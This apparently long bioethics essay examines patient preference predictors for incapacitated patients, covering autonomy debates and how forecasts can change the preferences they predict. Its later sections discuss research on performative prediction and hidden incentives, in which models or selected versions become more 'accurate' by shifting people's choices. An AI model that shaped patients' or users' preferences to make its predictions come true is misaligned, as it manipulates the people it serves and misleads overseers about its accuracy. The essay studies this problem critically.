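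Predicted ratings seem more useful as information than as a target. They give some indication of what life is like for people who have had the operation, which healthy people tend to misjudge. Developers who want to predict considered preferences could show survey participants these ratings before asking them to choose.

### Where the targets disagree

Suppose doctors expect the woman to survive with the tracheostomy and need a great deal of help, and a good model predicts that she would rate her life afterwards as fairly satisfying. What they should do still depends on what she was like and which target they adopt.

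| What she was like | Her answer | Her considered preference | The life she endorsed | Her predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She said no to most things until someone explained them, and cared most about being with her family | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| She had a horror of anything touching her throat, which no explanation could shift and which she thought baseless | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
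| She prized independence and assumed that life with a disability would be unbearable, but talking to survivors would have changed her mind | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| She went along with whatever doctors proposed, but had nursed her husband for years and was sure that she never wanted to live that way | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

In the first three rows, a model that forecasts her answer would correctly output "refuse" each time. Her doctors couldn't tell from that output which row described her. Her daughter might well know, because the rows differ in why her mother would refuse and what she thought of her own reasons.

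There is little reason to follow her answer in the first row, which reflects only a habit of saying no. The second row depends on what we require of a considered preference. If we require only that she has the facts and time to think, she is still afraid and refuses. If we require something closer to Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, the fear might disappear, and the recommendation would be the same as for the life she endorsed. With Phillips and Wendler's approach, we reach that recommendation more directly, by asking what she thought of the fear.

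The third row is the hardest. If hearing from the survivors would have corrected a false belief about what she would be able to do and feel, it seems right to treat her as she would have wanted had she known. But if it would have persuaded her to care less about independence, her daughter could fairly say that this was a change in values her mother never made. The two would look much the same from the outside. A developer could try to separate them by asking survey participants who changed their minds what had changed, although people aren't always good at telling.

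In the fourth row, doctors who relied on a forecast of the patient's answer would operate on her even though she had thought carefully about such a life and rejected it. Her predicted rating wouldn't prevent this, because she might adapt and be fairly content. Her considered preference and the life she endorsed both count against the operation, and they rest on something she knew at first hand.

She might also fit none of these descriptions. If she valued both her family and her independence, and had never had to choose between them, either treatment could fit the life she wanted. A model might still correctly predict that she would have said no. Phillips and Wendler's remark about the socks implies that her daughter needn't follow that prediction. The daughter may still feel that she should, because even an arbitrary choice would have been her mother's own.

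## Does acting on a correct prediction respect the patient's autonomy?

Suppose the hospital's model is right about the woman in intensive care. She would have refused the tracheostomy whether tired or rested, before or after an explanation, and refusing also fits the life she endorsed. Her doctors don't operate because of the prediction. She has received the treatment she would have chosen, so it isn't obvious what anyone could object to.

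Several philosophers argue that the doctors could do all this and still fail to respect her autonomy, roughly her authority over her own life. They disagree about whether what is missing is the right kind of evidence, reasons she would recognise as hers, her permission to use a model, or an actual decision by her.

### The case for getting the answer right

Rid and Wendler proposed the PPP partly out of respect for patients. A woman who could once run her own life still has some claim to have it go her way after she falls unconscious. If her doctors give her the treatment she preferred, they treat her as someone whose view of her own life counts. Relatives try to do this too, but they often guess wrong, so a more accurate model should help them respect more patients.

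Sharadin spelled out the reasoning in the 2019 commentary on which facts a model should include. Doctors listen to an advance directive or a daughter because each is a way to find out what the patient would have decided, and a predictor is another. If that is what gives the directive and the daughter their moral standing, a predictor should have it too.

The commentary is about Mr T, an 88-year-old man with throat cancer that has spread to his brain. He can't speak, and he has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that black Americans tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether the team should conclude that Mr T, who is black, would want a feeding tube and a tracheostomy. A colleague doubts that population data can establish what one patient wants. Many people would share that unease even if the conclusion were true.

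### The blue bus

The philosopher Stephen John argued in 2014 that respect for autonomy limits the categories we may use when we decide for someone. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compared this worry to an existing one in law about "naked" evidence, which shows only how common something is in a group and nothing about the particular case.

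The standard example starts with a blue bus hitting Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in town, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A fairly reliable witness thinks the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. Jane sues the Blue Bus Company, and because this is a civil case, she only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If the witness is right four times in five, the probability that she has sued the right company is

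(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 0.96

Yet most American courts would reject Jane's claim, even if the company ran 999 of every 1,000 blue buses. But she might well win without statistics if her only witness testified to seeing the Blue Bus Company's name on the bus, although that testimony would put the probability closer to 80%. So the courts must require something other than a high probability.

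Sharadin then describes a hypothetical medical counterpart, which nobody has proposed putting into practice. A man writes an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care (care aimed at comfort) in certain circumstances. He later ends up in those circumstances and loses the capacity to make his own decisions. The hospital's ethics board finds that 99.94% of people like him want such care, concludes that he was probably mistaken about his own preference, and has the doctors provide the care.

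The man seems to have a complaint, but Sharadin finds it hard to say what it is. He can't complain that he isn't getting what he wants, because people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences, and we can make the statistic strong enough that the board is more likely to be right about his than he was. Sharadin also doubts that the man can complain about the board ignoring his directive, unless he had an odd attachment to the directive for its own sake.

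This seems to overlook that a directive is a decision as well as a piece of evidence. Suppose an election official changes a woman's ballot because 99.94% of voters like her support the other party. She can object even if she has no special attachment to the piece of paper, or if she ticked the wrong box.

One of Sharadin's two explanations for the unease about statistics is that relying on them really does threaten autonomy, because it treats a person's preferences as if membership of a group had produced them. Almost everyone who refuses palliative care thinks they do so for reasons, not because they are unmarried graduates in their thirties.

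The other diagnosis is that acting on a correct prediction only seems to threaten autonomy. Suppose a guest brings wine to a host who listens to National Public Radio, knowing that NPR listeners tend to prefer wine to beer. If the guest explains the choice by saying "Well, I know you listen to NPR!", the host may feel insulted, because the answer suggests that a carefully developed taste is just a by-product of listening to the radio. But the guest need not believe that. The guest could explain that they wanted to bring something the host would like and had only the statistic to go on, and then it would be unreasonable for the host to stay offended. Group membership may influence the host's taste, but if any outside influence made a preference less than autonomous, people would have almost no autonomous preferences.

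Sharadin leans towards the second diagnosis, but concludes only that anyone who thinks naked statistics are a genuine problem in court should also worry about them in hospital.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler answered in 2022 that the two settings differ. A defendant starts with a presumption in his favour, and the law has reason to be strict about what can overturn it. When nobody knows what a patient wanted and the medical case is evenly balanced, there is no presumption to overturn, and the doctors have to do something. They also pointed out that a predictor can be given everything known about a patient, so its evidence will seldom be naked. It will be most naked for patients like Mr T, who have nobody to speak for them and for whom any evidence is better than none. This is a good answer for Mr T, but it doesn't justify the ethics board, because the man's directive created a presumption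 in favour of what he wrote.

Unlike a good witness's testimony, a correct statistic would stay the same if the facts of the case were different. Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher discussed this difference in "Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" (2012). If a Red Bus Company bus had hit Jane, a witness would probably have seen a different name, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 99% of the blue buses. Similarly, if the woman in intensive care had been one of the few people of her age and background who would accept a tracheostomy, a model given only her age and background would still have predicted a refusal. The model's prediction that she would refuse is therefore correct, but it doesn't depend on what she herself thought.

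Relatives don't always do better on this test. In the stroke study, a few patients would have refused the clot-dissolving drug, and most of their surrogates predicted that the patients would accept it. Enoch and colleagues also believed that courts should care about sensitivity mainly because it affects incentives. If courts convicted people on statistics, people would have less reason to obey the law, since their own conduct would hardly affect the verdict. That reason doesn't apply at a hospital bedside, where nobody is deciding whether to obey the law.

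### Reasons the patient would recognise

John replied to Sharadin in 2018, agreeing that we can use a correlation without claiming that it reveals a cause. But John traced the unease to predictions that don't fit how the patient understands herself. For example, Jane might have grown up in a churchgoing family, later thought hard about her religion, and decided that it was true. Her upbringing shaped her views, but she endorses them, so they are still her own. A model that predicts her choice from her religion uses a category that she would use herself, but she never thinks about her age, so the same correct prediction made from it wouldn't fit her view of herself.

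John thinks this explains why people might want a relative to decide even if a model would be right more often. A relative will at least try to think as the patient did. Similarly, John suggests, a parent might prefer a birthday present their son chose by thinking about them over a better one chosen by a shopping algorithm. But John also accepts that giving patients what they want is part of respecting them. These two parts of respecting autonomy conflict here, and John doesn't say how to settle the conflict.

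In the 2019 commentary, Sharadin has similar intuitions about which facts should count. Most people would let a model use a patient's religion, but would object if it used his preference for basketball over American football, even if that predicted his choice equally well. Unlike taste in sport, religion is central to most people's sense of who they are.

In another of Sharadin's examples, the problem lies more in the preference itself than in the category used to predict it. Suppose victims of long-term domestic abuse often refuse palliative care because they have come to believe that their suffering matters less than other people's. A model that included a history of abuse might correctly predict such a refusal, but Sharadin thinks we shouldn't base a patient's treatment on a preference that rests on such a false belief. Removing the history of abuse from the model's data wouldn't solve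 the problem if the model could still predict the refusal from other information.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied to John that a predictor uses a patient's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for her to want it. They imagine a surrogate, Suarez, deciding whether a woman called Tilquin should have intensive treatment after a car crash. Tilquin wasn't proud of her birthplace and didn't want anyone to consider it in decisions about her. The predictor has a 75% chance of matching what she wants if Suarez enters her birthplace, and a 55% chance if he leaves it out.

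They argue that respect for Tilquin's autonomy favours entering the birthplace, because her treatment becomes part of her life and Suarez's reasons for choosing it don't. On this view, her wish about her birthplace still counts, but as a separate consideration to weigh against her autonomy. But excluding the wish from her autonomy altogether is odd. It was a wish about how other people should make decisions about her, which seems as much her business as the treatment is.

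### A patient who doesn't want a model to decide

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, extends the objection to every preference about how others work out or decide one's treatment. Mainz calls these preferences second-order, and preferences about the treatment itself first-order. (Frankfurt's second-order desires are instead about which desires to have.) A patient might want her family to decide, might want to spare them the decision, or might not want a model to have any part in it.

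Mainz gives the example of Adam, who hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say if he ever loses capacity. He then has a severe brain haemorrhage. His mother believes he would not want life support, and the rest of the family believes he would. His mother is right, though Adam never told anyone. If the doctors respect his wish to exclude her, he will stay on life support against his first-order preference. A predictor could get that preference right, but Mainz sees no principled reason to rank it above Adam's preference about who decides, and thinks that ignoring the wish about his mother would be worse in this case.

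According to Jardas and colleagues, most patients care more about which treatment they get than about how others choose it. Mainz replies that this doesn't justify using a predictor by default, since about 15% of patients in one survey didn't want one. Mainz argues that if 15% of patients didn't want life support, nobody would think this alone justified withholding it by default. But that comparison seems to support using a predictor by default. Hospitals would still provide life support by default and try to find out who didn't want it, and they could do the same with predictors.

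Trying to find out whether Adam would want a predictor used could lead to a regress, because the best way might be to ask a predictor, and he might have a view about that too. Mainz doubts that people care equally about every level of preference, and most people probably have no views beyond the second. The objection also applies to any method of working out a patient's preferences, including asking relatives. Doctors could avoid it by ignoring those preferences and doing what they think best, but that would respect the patient's autonomy even less. Mainz therefore recommends developing predictors while taking second-order preferences more seriously.

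If Adam told someone that he wanted to exclude his mother, he gave an instruction; otherwise, others have to guess his wish. Schwan (2022), in *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor*, uses the terms "authenticity" and "sovereignty", which help explain this difference. Concern for authenticity is about whether choices fit a person's own commitments, while concern for sovereignty is about whether she controls what is hers to control. A correct forecast can serve a patient's authenticity, but it can't exercise her sovereignty because the forecast isn't something she does.

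Schwan argues that decision-making capacity matters because the two concerns are more likely to agree when a patient has it. A competent woman who refuses an operation has exercised control, and her refusal probably fits her values. Without capacity, the two concerns can conflict. Suppose the woman in intensive care half wakes, still too confused to make the decision, and pushes away the doctor's hand when he touches her throat. A model might correctly predict that she would have wanted the operation. Her doctors may have good reason to follow the model, but on Schwan's view some concern about overriding her remains even though she lacks capacity.

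### Does it help if the data are hers?

Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to meet these objections. Their paper opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might predict that she would want it to stop, because most women like her would. A P4 built from her own writing might indicate that she would want it to continue. It could also search for her views on who should decide, and estimate whether those mattered more to her than the treatment itself. People could choose in advance which of their records it used, or refuse to have one.

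Letting people refuse answers Mainz well for anyone who gets the chance. Using a patient's own data answers the objection about statistics less completely. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, grants for the sake of argument that the P4 escapes that objection, but evidence about a single person can be statistical too. Suppose a P4 predicts that a man would refuse surgery because he has refused nine of the last ten treatments he was offered. That record is about him, but it shows how often he refuses treatment, not what he thinks of this operation. Courts are also wary of such evidence, and American prosecutors generally can't prove that a man committed a burglary by showing that he has committed others.

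Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, think that personal data would not be enough to respect a patient's autonomy, even if the technical problems were solved. They think respect means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences and applying it, which requires knowing her and her life story, since a decision can match her preference by pure luck. They add that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy, because respect involves two people recognising each other.

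Earp and colleagues had already argued that a requirement to appreciate the patient's reasons sets a double standard. Suppose a daughter recently talked with her mother and correctly reports what her mother said she wanted, but has no idea why her mother wanted it. Few people would accuse the daughter of failing to respect her mother. Many patients can't explain their preferences either.

The example shows that a surrogate can pass on a decision without understanding it. But a P4 has no decision to pass on, so it has to infer one, and someone who doesn't know the reasons behind a preference can easily extend it to the wrong case. For example, a woman who hated hospitals because of the noise might accept a tube that would let her go home. Understanding therefore matters for accuracy, but it is harder to show that anything is missing when an inference is correct and reliable without it.

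If respecting the patient takes an autonomous agent, the daughter and the doctors are autonomous agents, and they can use a model to respect the patient just as they can use an interpreter. Starke and Jox foresee this reply, and think that once a model has proved more accurate, relatives won't feel able, or won't be allowed, to disagree with it, so in practice the model will decide. In a small study by Thiha and colleagues, relatives often overrode the model even when it was right, which suggests otherwise. But those relatives were taking part in research, and a hospital could put relatives under more pressure to agree with the model. Relatives and doctors do find these decisions distressing, and Starke and Jox also fear they will be tempted to leave the decisions to the model.

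### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Earp and colleagues wanted the P4 to be accurate and to base its predictions on the patient's own values. Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that it can do both only if the patient's files already contain evidence that bears directly on the decision. In that case, the family and doctors would do better to read the evidence themselves. If the files contain no such evidence, the P4 relies on the language model's defaults. If a woman orders Chinese food and watches horror films, for example, it might predict that she would refuse life support because people who do both tend to refuse it. Even if that were correct, the P4 would only appear personal, because it would be predicting from population patterns rather than from her own values.

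Marchegiani tests the dilemma on Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, she had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A P4 would predict that she would refuse life support. But anyone who read the messages would also learn that they were recent and came from a long, serious conversation with someone she trusted. Fine-tuning loses that context because the model learns from her words without tracking when she wrote them, to whom, or whether she was joking.

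In another version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a friend she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgement. A fine-tuned model will tend to reproduce whatever she wrote most often. Developers can give more weight to some sources, but that wouldn't help here because both sets of messages are recent and private.

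Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would work in these steps:

1. Software divides the patient's emails, messages and posts into passages, and keeps the date and source of each.
2. A language model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. A clinician enters the question, and the system turns it into two opposing statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage".
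4. The system finds the passages closest in meaning to each statement and shows them word for word, with links to the originals.

Alice's family might see an email in which she told her sister that living on machines wasn't living, and a message telling her partner that she didn't want to leave her children. They and the doctors would have to decide how to interpret them. Marchegiani counts showing both as a strength, because a single confident answer would hide the conflict. But the retriever would be worse for privacy than a single answer. It might show Alice's mother a conversation about an affair, and it would expose what friends had written to Alice.

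The dilemma is strongest against a P4 that relies on fine-tuning alone. A language model can also search a patient's files, quote what it finds and explain how it weighs the passages, which would preserve their dates and context. Marchegiani mentions that Earp and colleagues considered retrieval only as a supplement to fine-tuning. Using both seems better than using either alone, as long as the family can check the quotations.

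Defenders of the P4 can also question whether evidence is either direct or useless. Suppose the woman in intensive care never wrote about ventilators. She did turn down a hip operation, complain about needing help in the shower after a fall, and move out of her daughter's house after a week because she hated being looked after. None of this settles anything, but weak clues can add up. By Bayes' rule,

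odds after the clues = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where each L is how many times more common that clue is among people who would refuse than among people who would accept. If the odds start even and there are six independent clues with L = 1.5, the final odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, which is a 92% chance that she would refuse. A retriever might miss all six, because a complaint about the shower isn't close in meaning to a statement about brain damage.

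This reply has two limits. First, it assumes the clues are independent. If all six come from the same dislike of being fussed over, together they may be little stronger evidence than one of them, which would leave the chance nearer 60%. Second, we can learn each L only by comparing people, so the inference still rests on population statistics. But the daughter also relies on general knowledge about people when she interprets her mother's behaviour. She understands why her mother moved out after a week partly because she knows what that usually means. If using such knowledge ruled out respect for the individual, relatives couldn't show that respect either.

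Marchegiani concedes that whether a P4 can be accurate without direct evidence is an empirical question, but thinks it would have to outperform the retriever by a good margin to make up for being less transparent. That seems reasonable, though nobody has compared the two.

### Is substituted judgment about autonomy at all?

So far both sides have assumed that it is possible to respect the autonomy of a patient who can't decide, and have disagreed about how. Annoni (2025), in *It is not about autonomy*, rejects this assumption. Annoni argues that autonomy depends on the person's own decision, so giving someone the "right" treatment isn't the same as respecting their autonomy. Huang and Cong (2025) point out that Annoni keeps substituted judgment and denies only that autonomy justifies it.

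*Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the main argument, which is Annoni's. If doctors respect an unconscious patient's autonomy by doing what fits her values, they should be able to respect a competent patient's autonomy in the same way. But then a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo and still respect her autonomy, as long as the doctor reasonably assumed she would approve. This is plainly wrong, so Annoni concludes that doing what fits someone's values isn't enough to respect their autonomy.

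In the blog post *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni gives other reasons to build predictors. They could help families honour a patient's unique identity and make a hard decision easier to bear. The second reason needs care. Moore and colleagues credit Brudney with admitting that asking what the patient would have wanted is sometimes a way of making things easier for the staff or the family.

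Earp and colleagues reply that they want to respect the autonomy an unconscious patient used to have, and that they never claimed she has any left. When a patient can choose, her choice has priority, and deceiving her undermines it whatever her values are. When she can't, doctors should look to her advance directive, and then to her values and preferences. Earp and colleagues regard respect for autonomy as a matter of degree, so a decision based on her values respects it more than one based only on other people's view of what is good for her.

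They also object that Annoni's standard, "explicit, first-person, actual and specific consent", would rule out practices that most bioethicists accept. Advance directives can't cover every situation. People who donate tissue to a biobank consent to research that nobody has planned yet, and doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies without any consent.

The emergency example supports Annoni's view more than Earp and colleagues' view. Paramedics who restart a stranger's heart know nothing about his values. They act for his good, and we approve without having to say that he in some sense agreed. Directives and biobank forms also pose little difficulty for Annoni's view, because somebody signed them. In a second reply, which Marchegiani quotes, Annoni says that the patient must have expressed the preference "through some specific act of self-determination". Marchegiani thinks this could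 include a long exchange of messages in which someone concludes that she wants to donate her organs, and a retriever could find such an exchange.

### What a hypothetical choice can do

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about parents and children) remarked in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday you would have sold me a painting for $100 because you didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. I can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday, even if I can prove that you would have agreed on Monday. You never agreed, and an agreement binds people because they make it.

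Similarly, a forecast that the man with motor neurone disease would accept a ventilator wasn't his consent. The daughter can say that her mother would have refused the tracheostomy, but not that she did refuse it.

Enoch accepts that hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent, but argues in "Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy" (2017) that it can still matter. Like Schwan, he separates two things people value under the name of autonomy. One is sovereignty, or having the final say, which a person can exercise only through actual choices. He calls the other non-alienation, which means living a life that fits one's own deep commitments. If someone would have agreed to a treatment because of what she cares about most, giving it to her keeps her life in line with those commitments, even though she never agreed.

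Given this distinction, Annoni can be partly right, and so can Earp and colleagues. Secretly giving a placebo is wrong even if it suits the patient's values perfectly, because the patient could have decided and the doctor took the decision away. An unconscious woman with no directive has made no decision for the doctors to override, but her life can still go with or against her commitments. Earp and colleagues call this second concern "autonomy" and Annoni calls it "identity", but the choice of term makes little difference in clinical practice. The man with the directive had already used his right to choose, so the ethics board wronged him for the same reason that the doctor wronged the placebo patient.

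Enoch's defence gives doctors a reason to follow a prediction only if the predicted choice comes from something the patient deeply cared about. It covers a lifelong Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood, but not a refusal that came from tiredness or a habit of saying no, however certain the prediction. This makes John's worry about categories more plausible. Religion is often a deep commitment, so a prediction based on it tends to show why the choice would matter to the patient, while a prediction based on her age shows only what she would choose.

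The woman in intensive care would have refused the operation for reasons that fit the life she endorsed, so her doctors have a reason to follow the forecast, though a weaker one than an actual refusal would give them. If she had refused while competent, they would have had to accept her decision even if they thought it a mistake. And if she woke tomorrow, able to decide, and asked for the operation, the forecast would give them no reason to hold back, even if the model had been right about what she would have said the day before.

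## Can predicting a preference change it?

If the woman in intensive care woke up able to decide, her doctor might tell her that a model with access to her records had predicted she would refuse a tracheostomy, and then ask what she wanted. She would be tired and would never have thought about the procedure before. If she refused, the prediction would be correct, but perhaps only because she had heard it.

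Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* bases a moral objection to preference predictors on the possibility that predicting a preference might change it. It starts from the fact that developers train models by rewarding accuracy. A forecast can become more accurate if it changes to match the world or if the world changes to match it. If a climate model forecasts three degrees of warming, burning enough carbon would make it right. Ordinary training doesn't specify whether the forecast or the world should change.

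A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts if people act on it. If a hedge fund's model forecasts that a share will fall and the fund publicly bets on it, other investors may lose confidence and sell. Forecasts of preferences can have similar effects. Preference shaping means causing someone's preferences to change from outside, and it is often harmless, as when a person moves to Mexico City and comes to like cilantro. Music and video services routinely shape preferences by showing people more of what a model predicts they will like, because people tend to like things more after repeated exposure.

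The argument then holds that doctors may sometimes be morally justified in trying to change a patient's mind for the patient's own good, for example by urging a Christian Scientist to accept a blood transfusion, but not in doing so to raise a model's accuracy. Sharadin imagines a doctor whose in-house model, Happy Patient, has predicted that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. The treatments are equally effective, and the patient says he prefers surgery. The doctor shows him statistics about deaths during surgery and gruesome pictures, and complains that he is ruining the model's score, and the patient asks for a referral.

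Sharadin accepts that forecasts may influence patients, since any forecast that people use may do so, but objects to shaping preferences as a means to accuracy. A hospital can stop a doctor from doing this by ensuring that the doctor gains nothing from the model's score. But Sharadin argues that nobody knows how to verify that a model's training hasn't favoured forecasts that become accurate by changing patients' minds. Developers therefore owe ethics committees that assurance before they test predictors on patients, and the committees should block the research until they get it.

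### How a forecast can make itself true

Suppose that 60 of 100 patients want option A and 40 want option B. A crude model predicts A for everyone. If the doctors don't show patients the forecasts, the model is right 60% of the time. If they do, and 10 of the 40 switch to A, it is right 70% of the time. The model has learned nothing about the patients, but a hospital that saw only the two scores might think its predictor had improved.

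Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when a decision-maker uses that model. If ℓ measures the error of a forecast, the model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it helps to produce:

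PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)]

The settings appear twice because changing them alters both the model's forecasts and the outcomes we use to score those forecasts. As a result, stability and optimality, which coincide in ordinary prediction, become different goals. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk.

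Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics works for patients. Suppose that, without any forecast, 70% of one group would accept an operation, which is μ = 0.2 above one half. A forecast that is θ above one half raises the share who accept by εθ, where ε = 0.2. (A second group, of whom 30% would accept, is the mirror image.) The two solutions are

θ_stable = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25

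θ_optimal = μ / (1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.33

| Model | Forecast for the first group | Share who accept after seeing it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone saw a forecast | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The developers start with the first model, find that 74% of patients now accept, and retrain. After a few more rounds, the forecast settles at 75%, and 75% accept. The optimal model's forecast is six or seven points too high, but the inflated forecast makes patients' answers more uniform, and the resulting gain in predictability outweighs the error.

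This example makes the distinction between a side effect and a means precise. The stable model changes some patients' minds, but its forecast only matches what they now say. The optimal model's forecast is too high because a high forecast moves people, which is the kind of shaping that Sharadin condemns. But the stable model accounts for five of the nearly seven points of movement. Even if developers could prove that their model never inflated its forecasts to move people, most of the influence in this example would remain, and a patient whose mind it had changed might not care whether the influence was a side effect or a means.

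An ordinary accuracy check would miss the problem because the stable model's forecasts are exactly right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that shape the data while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Retraining until the scores settle is not a safeguard either. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), it can lead to the worst available model, the one with the highest performative risk.

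### When there is nobody to persuade

The argument is weakest against the simplest predictors. Starke and colleagues trained theirs on answers that Swiss participants had already given to a survey. A forecast can't change those answers, so training on them can't reward a model for influencing anyone. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the general point that this incentive is absent when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A forecast also can't influence an unconscious patient, who never learns of it. If a model is trained once on an old survey and used only for patients who can't learn the result, its developers can give much of the assurance that Sharadin asks for by describing the set-up.

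The assurance is easy to lose, though. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise a program's score, and hidden if the learning method wouldn't reveal this. To test for hidden incentives, they built a game in which a program can cooperate with its future self: it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. They trained programs to maximise only the current round's score, so the programs shouldn't learn to cooperate, and with ordinary training they almost never did.

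Krueger and colleagues then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so their copies spread. In large populations cooperation became common, although each program's training still rewarded only immediate results. A simple method called Q-learning also produced lasting cooperation in three of five runs, without any copying.

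Developers of a hospital's predictor do something similar when they test several versions on patients and keep the most accurate. Suppose they test two versions on the same 100 patients as before. The first predicts A for everyone, changes 10 patients' minds and scores 70%. The second predicts B for everyone, with explanations so persuasive that 35 of the 60 patients who wanted A switch, and scores 75%. Without intending to change anyone's mind, developers who kept the more accurate version would have chosen the one that changed 35 minds instead of 10.

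Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating programs through separate copies of the game, so that no program benefited from its own earlier cooperation. The method worked well in the game but not in a simulated news service, where selecting for accuracy had made users' interests drift faster. Hospitals could rotate predictors between wards, but the method's failure in the more realistic simulation is a reason not to rely on it.

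### How forecasts get back into the data

The forecast could change what the woman's daughter says her mother wanted. Suppose the daughter sees the forecast of a refusal and then recalls several of her mother's remarks that fit it. If researchers later score the model against her account of her mother's wishes, they will be testing the forecast against an answer it influenced. This influence may be weak, since the relatives in Thiha and colleagues' small study often kept to their own view.

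Predictions can also affect later predictions through hospital records, even when the patient is unconscious. Suppose doctors perform a tracheostomy because a model predicted that the patient would accept it, but the record says only that he had the operation. A later model trained on past treatment decisions would learn from this as if he had chosen it himself. Krueger and colleagues cite a similar mistake in predicting deaths from pneumonia. Patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Developers can avoid this kind of mistake if the records state who made each decision and whether anyone had seen a prediction.

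Predicting a preference could change it most directly in advance care planning, in which people set out their wishes while they can still decide. A planning tool might forecast someone's choices, show her the forecasts and learn from her reactions. Because she is conscious, the forecasts could influence her, and the tool would need to keep asking her questions to keep learning.

### How far do forecasts move people?

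The longest line of evidence comes from films and television. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), people rated films they had rated before. Their ratings were highly consistent when they saw no prediction. When the researchers displayed a "predicted" rating one point above or below a person's original rating, the new ratings tended to move in the same direction.

Those participants were remembering films they had already seen. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) tested whether a forecast also affects opinions as people form them. In their first study, 206 people watched a television episode that was new to them. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, and told others that it had predicted 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers.

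In this study and two others, ratings moved towards the forecast. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reports that the effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had distorted the forecast. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed, so people weren't just copying the number they saw. Emory Business's *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* adds that a precise number or percentage biased people more than stars or a thumbs-up.

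A changed rating doesn't prove a changed preference. Someone who thought an episode was fairly good might rate it 4 instead of 3 because the forecast affected how she used the scale. But many services treat ratings as preferences. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that biased ratings go back into the system as data and make its forecasts look more accurate than they are.

More recent evidence suggests that people may change their choices merely because they believe an AI has predicted them. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran a version of Newcomb's puzzle with real money. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants saw no prediction before choosing, and no AI had made one.

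In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the certain dollar and took B alone, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger study, 42% to 45% took B alone with the supposed AI and 15% with a random process. Participants who believed in the AI thought on average that it was right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, even people who treat their choice as evidence of what is in the box should expect about $1.86 from taking B alone and $2.14 from taking both. Those who took B alone also rated the AI's accuracy about the same as those who took both, so belief in its accuracy doesn't fully explain their choices.

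Naito and Shirado interpret the result as a change in how people reasoned, not in what they wanted. This seems right, since the participants still wanted money. The difference would matter less to a hospital, because a patient who refuses treatment thinking the computer already knows her answer signs the same form as one who has come to prefer refusing.

Human forecasters aren't necessarily safer than AI ones. When Naito and Shirado put similar choices into stories about job interviews, mobile data coupons and freelance work, people gave up the certain benefit in 10.6% of answers when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had. A consultant who tells a patient "I expect you'll want to refuse" could therefore influence the patient more than a model would.

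In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the results each time. The supposed AI always predicted the same choice for a given person, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, partly because people for whom it always predicted "both" kept finding Box B empty and learned to take the dollar as well. The forecast became more accurate because it changed what they stood to gain, much as the bank's forecast did for the borrower.

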